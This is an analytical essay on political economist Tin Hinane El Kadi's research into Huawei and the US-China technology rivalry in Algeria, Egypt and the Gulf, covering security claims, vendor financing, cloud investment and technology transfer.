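# Tin Hinane El Kadi on the US-China Technology Rivalry and the Choices of the Global South

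## El Kadi's work and the dispute over Chinese technology

Tin Hinane El Kadi (also spelled Tinhinan El Kadi) is a political economist at the University of Oxford who studies Chinese technology companies in North Africa and the Gulf. She argues that developing countries gain little from taking a side in the technology contest between the United States and China. Dealing with both powers can bring better terms, but in her account the gains last only where governments also build up local firms and skills. She makes this argument most fully in her doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics (LSE), *Woven Networks* (2025).

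El Kadi is Departmental Lecturer in Technology and International Development at Oxford and a research associate at its Technology and Industrialisation for Development Centre, according to her Oxford staff profile, *Tinhinan El Kadi*. She has consulted for the World Bank, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute. An older LSE profile lists her as an associate fellow in Chatham House's Middle East and North Africa programme. Earlier she worked in the Algiers office of Huawei, the Shenzhen company that leads China's telecoms equipment industry. She later used her contacts from that job, in Algeria and Egypt, to find people to interview, as she explained in *Unpacking China's Digital Ascent in the Global South* (2025). She therefore knows the company partly from the inside, which readers may count for or against her.

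El Kadi's writing on Huawei began to reach a policy audience in April 2022, when Carnegie published her *How Huawei's Localization in North Africa Delivered Mixed Returns*. In 2024, the journal *The Information Society* published her article on technology transfer, the passing of knowledge from a foreign firm to local firms and workers that lets them make or design things themselves. The working-paper version, *Learning Along the Digital Silk Road*, drew on a little over 70 interviews. The number had grown to 107 by the time of her thesis and her 2025 article in the journal *Global Policy*. The 2024 article is an earlier version of a thesis chapter, so these works report the same fieldwork at different stages, and their agreement does not independently confirm the findings.

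El Kadi writes about countries in the Global South, a loose term for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. She also applies the term to the rich Gulf states.

### What the two powers are contesting

The rivalry runs through several layers of technology, and the two countries are not equally strong in each.

Network equipment carries the data and includes fibre-optic cables, 4G and 5G antennas and base stations, and the routers and switches that direct traffic. Chinese firms are strongest in this area. Huawei and its partly state-owned Chinese rival ZTE compete with Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, and with the American company Cisco in equipment for businesses and institutions. According to a widely repeated estimate, Huawei accounts for 70% of Africa's 4G networks. Some experts have challenged the figure, but El Kadi thought it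 was probably not far wrong when she discussed it in *Tin Hinane El Kadi*, a University of Oxford interview from her doctoral years.

Data centres are buildings full of servers that store and process data, and cloud companies rent out that capacity over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the business worldwide. Chinese companies are challengers, though they have made headway in the Gulf. El Kadi (2025), in *Chinese Technologies. Explaining MENA’s Embrace of the Digital Silk Road*, listed Alibaba Cloud data centres in Jeddah and Dubai, a partnership between Tencent Cloud and the Saudi communications ministry, and a Saudi memorandum with Huawei in December 2022 that covered cloud computing and AI. (MENA stands for the Middle East and North Africa.)

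The data centres contain the advanced chips that train and run AI systems. The United States leads in these chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the ones that most AI developers want, and the US government restricts their sale to China.

AI models are the trained software that answers questions, writes code or recognises images. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the most capable ones. Chinese companies are some months behind, but they lead in open models, which anyone may download, adapt and run on their own machines. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted wide attention with models that observers ranked alongside OpenAI's. El Kadi noted in the closing pages of her thesis that DeepSeek had spent far less and used fewer chips than its American rivals.

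A government can buy different layers of its technology from different countries, such as a Huawei mobile network and an American cloud service, and El Kadi describes such mixtures as normal in the interview. The two powers stand to win more than individual contracts. In the thesis, El Kadi traces American dominance to the basic protocols of the internet, which grew out of a network funded by the US Department of Defense, and to the standards bodies that formed around them. Foreign companies had to accept American norms to take part, and a few American platforms later became central to commerce and data exchange. China is now competing for the economic, political and intelligence advantages that once went to Washington.

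### Restrictions on Huawei since 2019

In 2019 the US government blacklisted Huawei and pressed other countries to avoid it, arguing that its equipment could serve as a Trojan horse for Chinese intelligence. Huawei denied this. That June, Donadieu (2019) reported in *Huawei turns to Africa to offset US blacklist* that the company was trying to strengthen its already firm position in Africa. The sanctions also disrupted Google's Android system on Huawei phones, so the company wrote its own operating system.

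Congress then dealt with networks inside the United States. Under a law that took effect in 2020, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, publishes a "Covered List" of equipment that Congress or a national security agency has found to pose an unacceptable risk. Huawei and ZTE were among the first entries, in March 2021. That November Congress ordered the FCC to stop approving listed equipment, and in 2022 it did so, as the FCC recounts. The ban applied only to new models, so dealers could still import and sell older models that already had approval. In June 2026 the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026) ended this for all equipment listed by the end of 2024, agreeing with a Washington think tank that the older models were often functionally identical to the banned ones. Owners may keep using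 equipment they have already bought.

Washington's allies followed at different speeds. Britain banned Huawei from its 5G networks in July 2020, but Huawei equipment was already powering a commercial 5G service in South Africa at the time, as Nyabiage noted in *As Western nations close doors to Huawei*. The first Trump administration also took its campaign to developing countries through the Clean Network, a programme that urged governments to keep Chinese suppliers out of their digital infrastructure. The Biden administration used similar language. In May 2022 the deputy secretary of state, Wendy Sherman, said that African countries choosing Huawei were "giving up their sovereignty", and Beijing accused her of trying to damage its ties with the continent, according to Nanyang Technological University's *United States and China trade barbs over Huawei in Africa again* (2022).

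The European Union has been slower. Its 5G Security Toolbox of 2020 was voluntary, and member states applied it so unevenly that the Commission lost patience, Euronews (2026) reported. In January 2026 the Commission proposed binding rules in a revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act. The draft names no company, although officials acknowledge that it builds on old concerns about Huawei and ZTE. It would require mobile networks to phase out what the Commission calls high-risk suppliers within 36 months. It would also have allowed the Commission to designate whole countries as sources of cyber risk, and suppliers with ties to those countries could then have lost access to essential infrastructure.

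Member states have since weakened the proposal. They asked for a deadline that takes account of the level of risk, the state of each network and the available alternatives, according to a Reuters report summarised in Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reported on 30 November that they had dropped the power to designate countries altogether late that month. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, cited reporting by Politico that governments feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Regulators could still ban or remove individual companies' equipment, including Huawei's. As of early December 2026, the United States has shut its market to Huawei's network equipment, while the EU is still arguing about how quickly, and on what legal basis, to do something similar.

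### The Digital Silk Road

Much of the alarm about Chinese technology in developing countries concerns the Digital Silk Road. The Chinese government launched it in a 2015 white paper as the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme for building infrastructure abroad. It includes fibre-optic cables, 5G networks, data centres and "smart cities", which use sensors, cameras and software to run urban services. It also includes the BeiDou satellite system, China's alternative to the American GPS, and the foreign business of apps and online marketplaces such as WeChat and Alibaba. The Digital Silk Road became more important after the Covid-19 pandemic, when many road and port projects stalled, borrowers worried about their debts, and policy circles in Beijing took up the phrase "small is beautiful".

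The Digital Silk Road has neither a clear boundary nor binding rules. It works through memoranda of understanding and policy guidelines, and El Kadi calls it an "umbrella label". In a podcast interview for the Atlantic Council (*Episode 5 Show Notes and Transcript*, 2022), she said that virtually any Chinese telecoms or data project now goes by the name. The host, the political scientist Jonathan Fulton, said a Chinese diplomat in the Gulf had similarly told him that any bilateral dealing counted as Belt and Road. Fulton added that companies have good reason to use the label because it helps them win support from Chinese lenders and officials.

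The companies' history is also hard to reconcile with a single master plan. Huawei opened offices in Cairo and Algiers in 1999, sixteen years before the Digital Silk Road existed, and it has fought price wars with ZTE in Africa. In a footnote to the thesis, El Kadi cites several scholars who regard the Digital Silk Road as a political slogan that came out of struggles within China, which various Chinese actors then adopted for their own purposes. She uses a broad working definition of it, Chinese-built digital projects abroad since 2015.

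Her emphasis has varied. On the 2022 podcast she also called the initiative "highly strategic" and described it as China's attempt to capture a digital space that the United States had dominated. It can be both vague and strategic, since a vague slogan may still signal where state banks should lend. But because the slogan is vague, nobody can say with confidence which projects belong to the Digital Silk Road, and claims about its effects are usually claims about Chinese technology contracts in general.

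### Three views of Chinese technology abroad

Writers disagree about what Chinese technology means for the countries that buy it. On the security view, common in American and other Western think tanks, Chinese equipment gives Beijing influence, and perhaps access to data, and helps spread an authoritarian model of the internet abroad. El Kadi cites Jonathan Hillman's book *The Digital Silk Road* (2021) as a leading example. On the optimistic view, which she associates largely with writers based in China, Chinese infrastructure closes the digital divide between people and countries with good internet access and those without. Wang Yiwei, for instance, presents the Belt and Road as the start of an "inclusive globalisation" after centuries of Western dominance. El Kadi herself sees a much larger role for host governments, which choose Chinese suppliers for their own reasons and shape what the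 suppliers do. But most of them have yet to turn the cables, data centres and training courses into technological upgrading, by which she means moving from using or assembling technology to more skilled and more valuable work.

### The reach of the evidence

Some of El Kadi's claims are better supported than others. Her interviews took place in Algeria and Egypt between October 2021 and July 2024, and they mostly concern telecoms equipment, training and data centres. Even on these subjects, her evidence is incomplete. She reports that government contracts with Huawei are difficult to obtain and that the company's local subsidiaries do not have to publish their accounts. For the Gulf, she relies on news reports, company announcements and other people's research, which provide much less information about the results of agreements than about what was signed.

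El Kadi's work contains even less on AI, which appears mainly as one item in a cooperation agreement or training programme, alongside cloud computing and 5G. The thesis is dated November 2025, but she wrote its conclusion in January of that year, just as DeepSeek's models came out. She lists the effect of Chinese open models on developers in the Global South as a subject for future research.

Her terms also differ a little from those of the wider debate. In the Oxford interview, she uses "not picking sides" to report what diplomats in Algeria and Egypt had told her was the best strategy for middle-income countries. In the thesis, she herself recommends "strategic autonomy", which she defines as the ability to make and carry out decisions without excessive reliance on external powers. Other writers on African technology policy speak of technological non-alignment, which means refusing exclusive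 dependence on either power's technology and buying from several suppliers on one's own terms. El Kadi's recommendation is similar, but it requires governments to do more than vary their suppliers.

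## Why governments have avoided choosing between American and Chinese suppliers

American officials have mostly discussed Chinese equipment as a security problem, while the governments they lobby have mostly treated it as a purchase. El Kadi thinks these governments had good reasons, though she does not refute all of the security case.

### The security case

Whoever runs a network can monitor its traffic and cut it off. In *Techno-Authoritarianism*, his testimony to a US congressional commission, Hillman said Beijing could use this access to learn of scientific breakthroughs as they happen, mergers while companies are still considering them, and patents before they are filed. In a crisis, he said, it could disable an adversary's communications, financial markets and military systems. Changing suppliers later would be expensive for a country. Operators often build 5G on top of their existing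 networks, so one that bought Huawei's 4G equipment may have to start again if it switches.

Chinese law adds to the worry because Article 7 of the PRC's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work and to keep its secrets. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes the agencies that receive this help as supporters of Communist Party rule. Beijing replies that the duty does not extend to Huawei's business abroad. The Financial Times quoted a vice-minister of foreign affairs, Zhang Yesui, as saying that "China asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" in other countries. Huawei also commissioned an opinion from a Chinese law firm and sent it to the FCC. These assurances would not help a buyer much if Beijing did make a demand,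 because Huawei would have to keep it secret. But the law shows only that China could make such a demand, which is not evidence that Huawei has spied.

Writers concerned about security usually cite the case of the African Union (AU). China built the AU's $200 million headquarters in Addis Ababa as a gift, and it opened in 2012. Huawei supplied most of the computer systems, according to New America's *What's the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019). In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that AU staff had noticed an unusual peak in data traffic between midnight and 2 a.m. The AU's servers had apparently been sending confidential data to a server in Shanghai every night for five years. De Tomas Colatin summarised the report in *African Union headquarters hack (2018)* and added that technicians had found microphones hidden in desks and walls.

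China's envoy Kuang Weilin called the spying report "preposterous and absurd", according to DW's *China calls AU spying report 'preposterous'* (2018), which also noted that Le Monde relied on anonymous AU sources. In February, the head of the AU Commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, backed China. According to Africanews' *AU has no secret files, nothing for China to spy on* (2018), he told reporters in Beijing that the AU had no secret dossiers and nothing to spy on. His denial carries little weight because he made it with the Chinese foreign minister at his side. The AU's actions are more telling. It acquired its own servers, declined China's offer to configure them and began encrypting its communications, according to Privacy International's *China spies on African Union Addis Ababa headquarter*. But accounts of those steps come from the same press investigation, and nothing in them shows that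 Huawei took part in any spying.

In a second incident, in January 2020, Japan's computer emergency team warned the AU about unusual traffic, and technicians found servers in an annex sending security-camera footage to a website linked to a Chinese hacking group. A Reuters journalist described the discovery to VOA, and China again dismissed the report. The China Global South Project's *China Accused (Again) of Spying on the African Union* argued that it hardly mattered who had built the headquarters, since Chinese hackers would have found a way in regardless. If that is right, avoiding Chinese equipment protects a government from only some kinds of Chinese spying.

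Other critics worry more about how buyers use the equipment than about spying by Beijing. Polyakova and Meserole (2019), in *Exporting digital authoritarianism*, counted at least 18 countries that used Chinese surveillance and monitoring systems and at least 36 governments that had held Chinese-led training on subjects such as "information management". In Ethiopia, the security services used ZTE equipment to monitor journalists and opposition activists. In Ecuador, 4,300 government cameras sent footage to the intelligence services. Venezuela hired ZTE to build a national identity card, a payment system and a database that would link citizens' transactions to their personal details and social media accounts. The examples also include a planned street-camera network in Singapore, so the totals are a poor measure of how much repression the exports caused.

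The Atlantic Council's 2025 report *Navigating the US-PRC tech competition in the Global South* also cited Zambia, where a 2019 investigation found that Huawei engineers had helped officials monitor political opponents. The report concluded that Chinese technology had had little effect in democracies but might help autocrats suppress dissent.

In her *Global Policy* article, El Kadi criticises Hillman for portraying a monolithic "China Inc." that transplants its model abroad with little local resistance, but his position is more qualified than that. In *Fear Won't Stop China's Digital Silk Road*, he complained that US officials were coming to see all Chinese infrastructure as dangerous, and he thought developing countries should welcome some of it. He also told the congressional commission that "in much of the world, cost trumps security", and El Kadi's reply starts from that claim.

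### Price and credit

El Kadi (2025) writes in *Local Visions* that Huawei and ZTE sell equipment for 20 to 30 percent less than Ericsson and Nokia without a loss of quality. Hillman used the same range, while the Atlantic Council put the gap at 30 to 40 percent and El Kadi said 10 to 30 percent on its podcast in 2022. These are rough industry estimates, and the gap varies with the type of equipment, but everyone in the dispute agrees that it is large and broadly agrees on the reasons. The Chinese state supports the two companies with grants, cheap loans and research money, and they spread their costs over a huge home market. El Kadi adds that their presence probably lowers prices even for customers who buy from someone else, because the European firms have to compete.

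Credit matters at least as much as price. A mobile operator that upgrades from 3G to 4G has to pay for the equipment years before subscribers pay for the service, and many operators in poorer countries cannot raise the money. Under vendor financing, the equipment seller also arranges the loan, usually from a Chinese state bank. In *Collective bargaining would help maximise gains from negotiations with leading tech firms*, an interview with Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme, El Kadi explained that the China Development Bank lent Huawei $10 billion in 2004 and $20 billion in 2009, which allowed the company to offer such deals. She quotes an employee of the Western equipment maker Alcatel-Lucent who did not expect Huawei to kill his company: "if we die, it will be at the hands of China Development Bank". Researchers at Johns Hopkins University counted more than 70 loan-backed projects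 involving Huawei in Africa between 2000 and 2019.

Her main example is Telecom Egypt, which wanted to build a 4G network in 2018. Huawei offered the equipment and brokered a $200 million loan. The deal involved the Bank of China and the China Export & Credit Insurance Corporation, a state insurer that covers lenders when foreign buyers fail to pay. Telecom Egypt could install the network at once and repay the loan over time, partly from what the network earned. Its chief executive, Ahmed El Beheiry, said the company had looked for long-term finance at the lowest possible cost, with payments that matched its cash flow. He also liked the "simplified purchasing process". Huawei won the order, which gave it a good chance of winning the later 5G order.

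The loan was convenient for Telecom Egypt, but it is harder to say whether it was cheap. El Kadi gives no interest rate or repayment period, and her description of the terms as favourable comes from the chief executive's statement. When one seller provides both equipment and credit, a low interest rate can make up for a high equipment price, or the other way round. Chinese loans also require the borrower to spend the money with Chinese contractors. Hillman pointed out that the initial price of Chinese projects often leaves out maintenance and running costs.

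El Kadi says Western firms could not match such packages, partly because rules of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, restrict loans and grants that require the recipient to buy from the donor's companies. This overstates the obstacle a little, because the rules she cites concern aid, and Western governments also support their own firms' sales through export-credit agencies. China's advantage lay more in how much credit it offered and how quickly it made deals.

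That advantage may be shrinking. The Atlantic Council calculated that China committed an average of $4 billion a year to telecoms and data projects abroad between 2006 and 2020. Announcements of new finance have tapered off since then, and some analysts think Ericsson and Nokia have been gaining ground. A government that chose Huawei in 2018 because of the credit might face a closer choice today.

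### What Washington offered instead

El Kadi responds to the charge of Chinese spying by arguing that American equipment would not keep foreign spies out either. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that American intelligence services had obtained the data of millions of people through US technology companies. According to Privacy International, people connected with the African Union believed that American and British agencies were also watching its headquarters. Even the summary of Hillman's *The Digital Silk Road* includes "many advantages currently enjoyed by the United States" among China's possible gains.

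On the Atlantic Council podcast, El Kadi said there was no strong evidence that Huawei used its network equipment to spy on customers, but she called spying "a real risk that nobody should ignore". She said the question with foreign equipment is often "who is going to spy on you", and that the lasting protection is to develop technology at home.

This is a good answer to an American official who claims that switching suppliers will make a country's data safe, but it does less to reassure the buyer. A second foreign power with access to the network adds risk, and the two powers may want different things from a small country. Most of the countries El Kadi discusses also cannot expect to make their own base stations soon. The AU responded to the Le Monde affair with its own servers and encryption, a more modest defence that did not require a national telecoms industry.

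The Clean Network campaign gave governments little reason to switch. El Kadi said in the Global Economic Governance Programme interview that Washington offered developing countries loans to replace Chinese equipment with American equipment that cost more and was "supposedly more secure". Egyptian policymakers told her they found this "very insulting", given how much infrastructure the country still lacked. Huawei's $200 million Telecom Egypt loan had given Egypt a 4G network, while the American offer would have put it into debt to replace a network that already worked. El Kadi supposed that other African leaders had reacted the same way, but she had no interviews to show it. By 2025, she was warning that projects of this kind risked looking "tone-deaf".

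The Algerian and Egyptian diplomats who favoured not picking sides also gave a more positive reason. They said that by working with whichever firm made the best offer on technology and cost, they could use the different powers to pursue their own economic, political and security goals. But in the same Global Economic Governance Programme interview, El Kadi says that Chinese prices and loans often leave Algeria and Egypt "with no other alternatives". The two statements are hard to reconcile, at least for network equipment, because a country with only one affordable supplier can refuse to join an American campaign against that supplier but cannot easily threaten it with a rival bid.

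Governments also do not always look for the best offer. In March 2024, Algeria's president, Abdelmadjid Tebboune, ordered officials to award Huawei the contract for a large government data centre. El Kadi reports that the government held no open tender and that the presidency cited the project's urgency and the country's cooperation with China. Algeria was free to choose, but without competing bids it could not know whether it was getting a good price.

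### Cloud services in the Gulf

The bargaining argument looks stronger where the customers are rich and both powers want the business. In *Local Agency Is Shaping China's Digital Footprint in the Gulf*, El Kadi (2025) examined cloud services in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), using policy documents and interviews with officials, experts and managers at Chinese and American firms. American companies were well ahead. Microsoft had four cloud regions, or clusters of data centres, in the area, and Amazon and Google had three each. Alibaba had been the first large international cloud company to enter the Saudi market, through a joint venture with a local firm, and Huawei and Tencent were expanding.

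El Kadi found that American and Chinese firms both built local data centres to meet rules on where companies may store data. Both also complied with local law when governments asked for information about users. Saudi and Emirati data-protection laws have broad exceptions, including for national security and diplomatic relations, so officials can obtain a great deal of user data. A Saudi dissident would therefore gain little protection from the state by using an American cloud. This is evidence against the idea that only Chinese companies serve authoritarian governments, but it does not settle whether a company also passes data to its home government, which is the subject of the intelligence-law argument.

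El Kadi also concludes that Gulf governments have used the competition between American and Chinese suppliers to secure investment. In March 2024 Amazon announced that it would invest more than $5.3 billion in Saudi Arabia and open a cloud region there by 2026. El Kadi says it did so "fearing the loss of market space to Chinese competitors".

Alibaba had already arrived when Amazon invested, so Chinese competition may well have added to the pressure on Amazon, but El Kadi does not show that the investment depended on it. Her study contains several other reasons for Amazon to invest. Saudi rules encouraged companies to store data inside the country. Forecasters expected data consumption in the region to grow by 400 percent between 2022 and 2028, and the consultancy McKinsey estimated that cloud services could generate up to $183 billion in value across ten Middle Eastern and North African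 countries by 2030. Amazon also had American rivals, including Microsoft, which already ran data centres in the UAE. To show that Chinese competition made the difference, El Kadi would need testimony or documents from Amazon, or a comparison with a similar market that Chinese firms had not entered, but she offers neither.

Egypt and Algeria could not easily copy the Gulf. Saudi Arabia can attract both the US and China with its oil money and its large, growing market, whereas Egypt needed a Chinese loan to build its 4G network.

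### From exported censorship to local demand

El Kadi was once closer to the security view. In *The Promise and Peril of the Digital Silk Road*, a Chatham House commentary, El Kadi (2019) warned that Chinese infrastructure came "with control over data flows". Chinese companies could use the data to identify and eliminate local competitors, and Beijing might monitor North African traffic for its intelligence services. She also feared that China would shape internet rules in ways that made censorship normal. In 2018, China had hosted sessions on its censorship and surveillance system for media officials from Morocco, Egypt and Libya. She wrote that repressive cybersecurity laws resembling China's had "usually" followed such meetings.

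El Kadi's leading example was Egypt, which passed a cybercrime law in 2018 that, in her words, infringed citizens' rights in the name of national security.

By 2025, El Kadi had shifted her emphasis to the buyers. She wrote that the spread of authoritarian digital practices in the region was "largely demand-driven" and reflected the priorities of local rulers more than Chinese pressure. In the Gulf study, she suggested that China's model might be spreading without China intending it, as leaders elsewhere copied it for their own purposes.

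She draws here on other scholars, especially Iginio Gagliardone, whose 2019 book compared Chinese technology projects in two African democracies, Kenya and Ghana, with those in two autocracies, Ethiopia and Rwanda. He found that Chinese firms supported both open and closed versions of the internet, depending on what the host government wanted. An article in War on the Rocks, an American security publication, similarly concluded that how countries use surveillance technology depends more on local politics than on Chinese grand strategy.

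El Kadi's position has changed only in part, mainly in her account of who takes the initiative. She had already written in 2019 that China's use of the internet to control its population appealed to semi-authoritarian governments, and in her 2025 *Global Policy* article she still says that Egypt's cybercrime law "draws on China's internet governance practices". Her fieldwork can support the new account only to a limited extent, since surveillance was not its main subject and only 13 of her interviewees were policymakers. Evidence on who first proposed a surveillance system would have to come from the police and intelligence agencies that bought it, or from the contracts.

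The Egyptian case fits the later view somewhat better. The training session did not necessarily cause the law that followed it, and the government had already been blocking websites for some time. El Kadi put the number of blocked sites in the hundreds over "the past few years", most of them belonging to media organisations. The government evidently wanted to censor, but Chinese officials may still have shown it how to write the law or run the system more effectively.

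### Whose choice it is

Local demand and Chinese supply are therefore compatible explanations. A ruler who wants to track opponents needs someone to sell him the equipment, and a cheaper system with a loan attached lets him track more of them. Polyakova and Meserole themselves called China the "supplier of choice" for illiberal regimes, which implies willing buyers. El Kadi is right that those buyers are not passive, but their choices are not necessarily good for the people they govern.

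El Kadi herself writes that the Gulf governments steered foreign companies "according to the interests of ruling elites". Where security services can read private data with little oversight, moving the data home from a foreign server may leave citizens more exposed. Having several suppliers can make this worse, because a government that loses access to one country's surveillance tools can turn to another's. But a ban on Chinese equipment would not have protected Saudi activists from Pegasus, the Israeli spyware that Saudi Arabia reportedly used against them.

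Ordinary people also gain from affordable networks. The share of Egyptians using the internet rose from 29 percent in 2009 to 72 percent in January 2020, according to figures that El Kadi cites, and Huawei's equipment contributed to the expansion. Users may also face more state surveillance, and how much they have to accept depends largely on courts, data-protection law and a press able to report abuses. In 2019 El Kadi called for an urgent revision of North Africa's laws on data protection and cybercrime. The four policy recommendations that open her 2025 *Global Policy* article cover suppliers, local skills and firms, regional cooperation and Western aid, but do not mention privacy or surveillance.

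## What Algeria and Egypt gained from Huawei

Diplomats El Kadi met in Algeria and Egypt recommended not picking a side between the US and China, and both countries have roughly followed that approach. They have bought heavily from Huawei and ZTE, while Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco also do business there. If refusing to pick a side brings development, more people in both countries should be online, and local engineers and firms should be able to do work they could not do before.

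### The 107 interviews

El Kadi compared two countries and, within each, the Chinese companies with other foreign ones. She included staff of Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco because research on Chinese firms often treats as peculiarly Chinese some habit that the whole industry shares. In her *Global Policy* article, El Kadi lists these groups:

- 25 current and former Huawei and ZTE engineers and managers
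- 21 experts and researchers
- 18 local subcontractors, suppliers and customers
- 16 students and instructors from the Chinese firms' training programmes
- 14 people from the three Western firms
- 13 policymakers

The thesis gives the same total but counts 17 people from the Western firms and only 8 policymakers, and it dates the last interviews to October 2024 instead of July. El Kadi does not explain the differences. They hardly affect her argument, but they are a reason not to rely on percentages drawn from any one group.

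Besides using her contacts from Huawei, where she had worked in 2015 and 2016, El Kadi found interviewees through referrals and by approaching engineers and officials on LinkedIn. Some people still suspected that she was collecting information for a rival company or a secret service, and some company representatives only repeated public relations messages. In Egypt she could not record interviews and took notes by hand.

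Interviews like these are a good way to learn how things work, such as what a course teaches or why an engineer turns down a local employer, but a much worse way to learn how often something happens. Interviewees who recommend one another may share opinions, and a competitor's engineer has reasons to complain about Huawei. Interviews also can't establish whether Huawei's presence made Algerian or Egyptian firms more productive.

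### More people online

El Kadi measured internet access using statistics from 2008 to 2022 for 132 economies, including 104 that had joined the Belt and Road Initiative and 28 that had not. She used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in internet use in countries that joined with the change over the same years in countries that did not. Members are poorer on average, so she gave more weight to the non-members that most resembled them. She also controlled for income, urbanisation, foreign investment, education spending and the price of internet and mobile services.

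Joining was associated with a 2.82 percentage point rise in internet access, measured from a year after a government signed up. In a country of 50 million people, that would mean about 1.4 million more people online.

The result held under several checks. Members and non-members had followed similar trends before the members joined, and the gap between them became statistically significant from the second year after joining. El Kadi's estimate was 3.14 points without the one-year delay and 2.62 with a two-year delay. Merging the overlapping control variables reduced it to 2.426. Adding a score for the quality of telecoms regulation also gave 2.426. One of these figures may be a copying error, since two different calculations rarely agree to three decimal places. A 2023 study by Ho, Narins and Sung, whose method she largely follows, also found that members' telecoms networks grew faster.

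This is decent evidence about the Belt and Road, but weaker evidence about Huawei. A country counts as a member once its government signs a memorandum, whatever it then buys. Huawei had already been in Algeria and Egypt for fourteen years when China launched the initiative. Membership may also bring power stations, roads and loans, any of which could help people get online. El Kadi acknowledges that she used membership as a stand-in because consistent figures on Chinese telecoms contracts do not exist. The effect is also small compared with the general growth of the internet. In Egypt, the share of people online rose by 43 percentage points in about a decade.

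Algeria's fibre network is a more direct example. In 2020 the state-owned operator Algérie Télécom hired Huawei and ZTE, without a public tender, to run fibre-optic cable into homes. According to the telecoms ministry, the number of households with fibre rose from 53,000 in November 2020 to 1.5 million three years later. About three-quarters of households with internet access still used slower technologies. Algerians got faster connections quickly, though another supplier might have done as well.

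### The phone factory in Algiers

The Algerian government also wanted industry. After oil prices fell in 2014, it was short of foreign currency, and in 2018 it banned imports of 900 products, including mobile phones. Huawei had about 6 percent of the Algerian phone market and did not want to lose it. After hard negotiations, Huawei and an Algerian partner, AFGO-Tech, opened an assembly plant in January 2019 in Oued Smar, an industrial zone outside Algiers. The plant was Huawei's first factory in Africa, and the company promised to bring advanced technology and production expertise to Algeria.

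The plant could make 15,000 phones a month at first and 30,000 later, according to El Kadi. It employed about 140 Algerians. Huawei sent some of the engineers to China to study its production methods, 12 according to the article and 18 according to the thesis.

But the workers were assembling phones that arrived from China partly or completely in pieces, and a line manager told El Kadi that even the boxes and the tape to close them were Chinese. (He also remembered making 2,800 phones a day. At that rate the plant would have passed its monthly capacity in eleven days, so one of the figures must be wrong or describe a brief peak.) A Huawei manager said the company had planned to raise the local share of production to 40 percent by buying batteries and chargers in Algeria, but had struggled to find suitable suppliers. The Algerian firms around the factory mostly imported components or sold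 the finished phones.

Huawei benefited from the arrangement. By August 2020 its market share had reached 12.3 percent, ahead of Condor, Algeria's own phone brand. A policy meant to build up Algerian industry had therefore helped a foreign company overtake a local one, although El Kadi does not separate the effect of the factory from the effect of the phones' price or quality. The authorities came to see phone assembly by Huawei and other foreign brands as "disguised import". They banned the kits, production stopped in January 2021, and the workers lost their jobs. The lines were still idle when El Kadi wrote her 2025 article.

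El Kadi uses the factory to show that a country can gain manufacturing without gaining much knowledge. Algeria's bargaining power over Huawei came from closing its market, and competition between Washington and Beijing played no visible part. The government used that power to get a factory, but El Kadi does not mention a binding schedule for local parts. The government then cut off the kits after two years, which gave local suppliers little time to develop. Algerian policy was therefore partly to blame for the limited gains, although Huawei also offered little.

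### Cairo's OpenLab and the Huawei academies

Egypt asked Huawei for research instead of a factory. A few months after the government published a plan to make the country a regional centre for innovation, Huawei announced an "OpenLab" in Cairo, which opened in 2017. It was one of eight in the world and the second in Africa, after Johannesburg. Huawei works there with local companies on applications for public safety, city management, digital government and education. An Egyptian engineer at the lab told El Kadi that it had no plans for research on more advanced technology such as sensors or AI. Huawei keeps that work for China and for countries such as France, where it opened its sixth research institute in 2020. One engineer's account from March 2022 is weak evidence of the lab's later plans, but the lab covers only 400 square metres, which suggests that Huawei never meant it to be a major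 research centre.

Training is Huawei's larger effort. The Chinese premier Wen Jiabao visited its Cairo training centre in 2009, where he told students he hoped Chinese companies would share their technology and quoted the proverb about teaching a man to fish. Huawei began setting up academies in Egyptian universities in 2013. In 2019 it agreed with three Egyptian ministries on a programme that aimed for 100 academies and 4,000 certified people. In Algeria it has equipped five university laboratories since 2021, and it says more than 3,000 young Algerians take its courses each year. Neither the Egyptian targets nor Huawei's own count for Algeria shows what trainees did after the courses.

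The academies prepare students for certificates in installing, running and repairing Huawei equipment. Cisco's certificates have long been the most respected in the field, and Huawei has tried to win students away by charging less. El Kadi gives these prices, which come from her interviews:

| | Cisco | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price of a certificate | $200 to $600 | $100 to $500 |
| During the Covid-19 pandemic | 50 percent discount | Free |

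Many of the students El Kadi interviewed chose Huawei's training when it was free. The company also donates expensive equipment to universities that certify enough students each year. ZTE does far less of this, although it is partly state-owned and might be expected to do more for China's image. This contrast supports her conclusion that Huawei trains people mainly to win customers.

### What local engineers and firms learned

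Local employees of Huawei and ZTE mostly rated the companies' training about 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. El Kadi criticizes the courses for teaching people to operate the companies' products but passing on little that would let a local firm compete with Huawei or ZTE.

El Kadi examined three ways that knowledge could spread from the two Chinese firms. Employees could take it with them when they left, but about 80 percent of the local staff she asked said they would go to another foreign company or abroad. Most local companies can't match what foreign firms pay these engineers. Knowledge could also reach customers, such as mobile operators. A ZTE engineer in Algiers told her that the company held some back so that customers would keep paying for maintenance: "we probably give our customers just about 50 or 60 per cent". Customers complained that manuals often came only in Mandarin. Finally, knowledge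 could reach the subcontractors who lay cables and put up towers. They said that most of their training was about health and safety, and that they could have absorbed more than they received.

A few subcontractors, however, had started their firms after working for foreign equipment makers, including Huawei and ZTE, and said they had taken useful management habits with them. Other former employees had moved into senior jobs at national operators. El Kadi therefore put it too strongly in her 2024 article when she wrote that the two companies had created "no meaningful learning opportunities" that helped domestic firms upgrade. Her thesis calls the opportunities "limited" and the overall record "at best mixed", which fits her interviews better.

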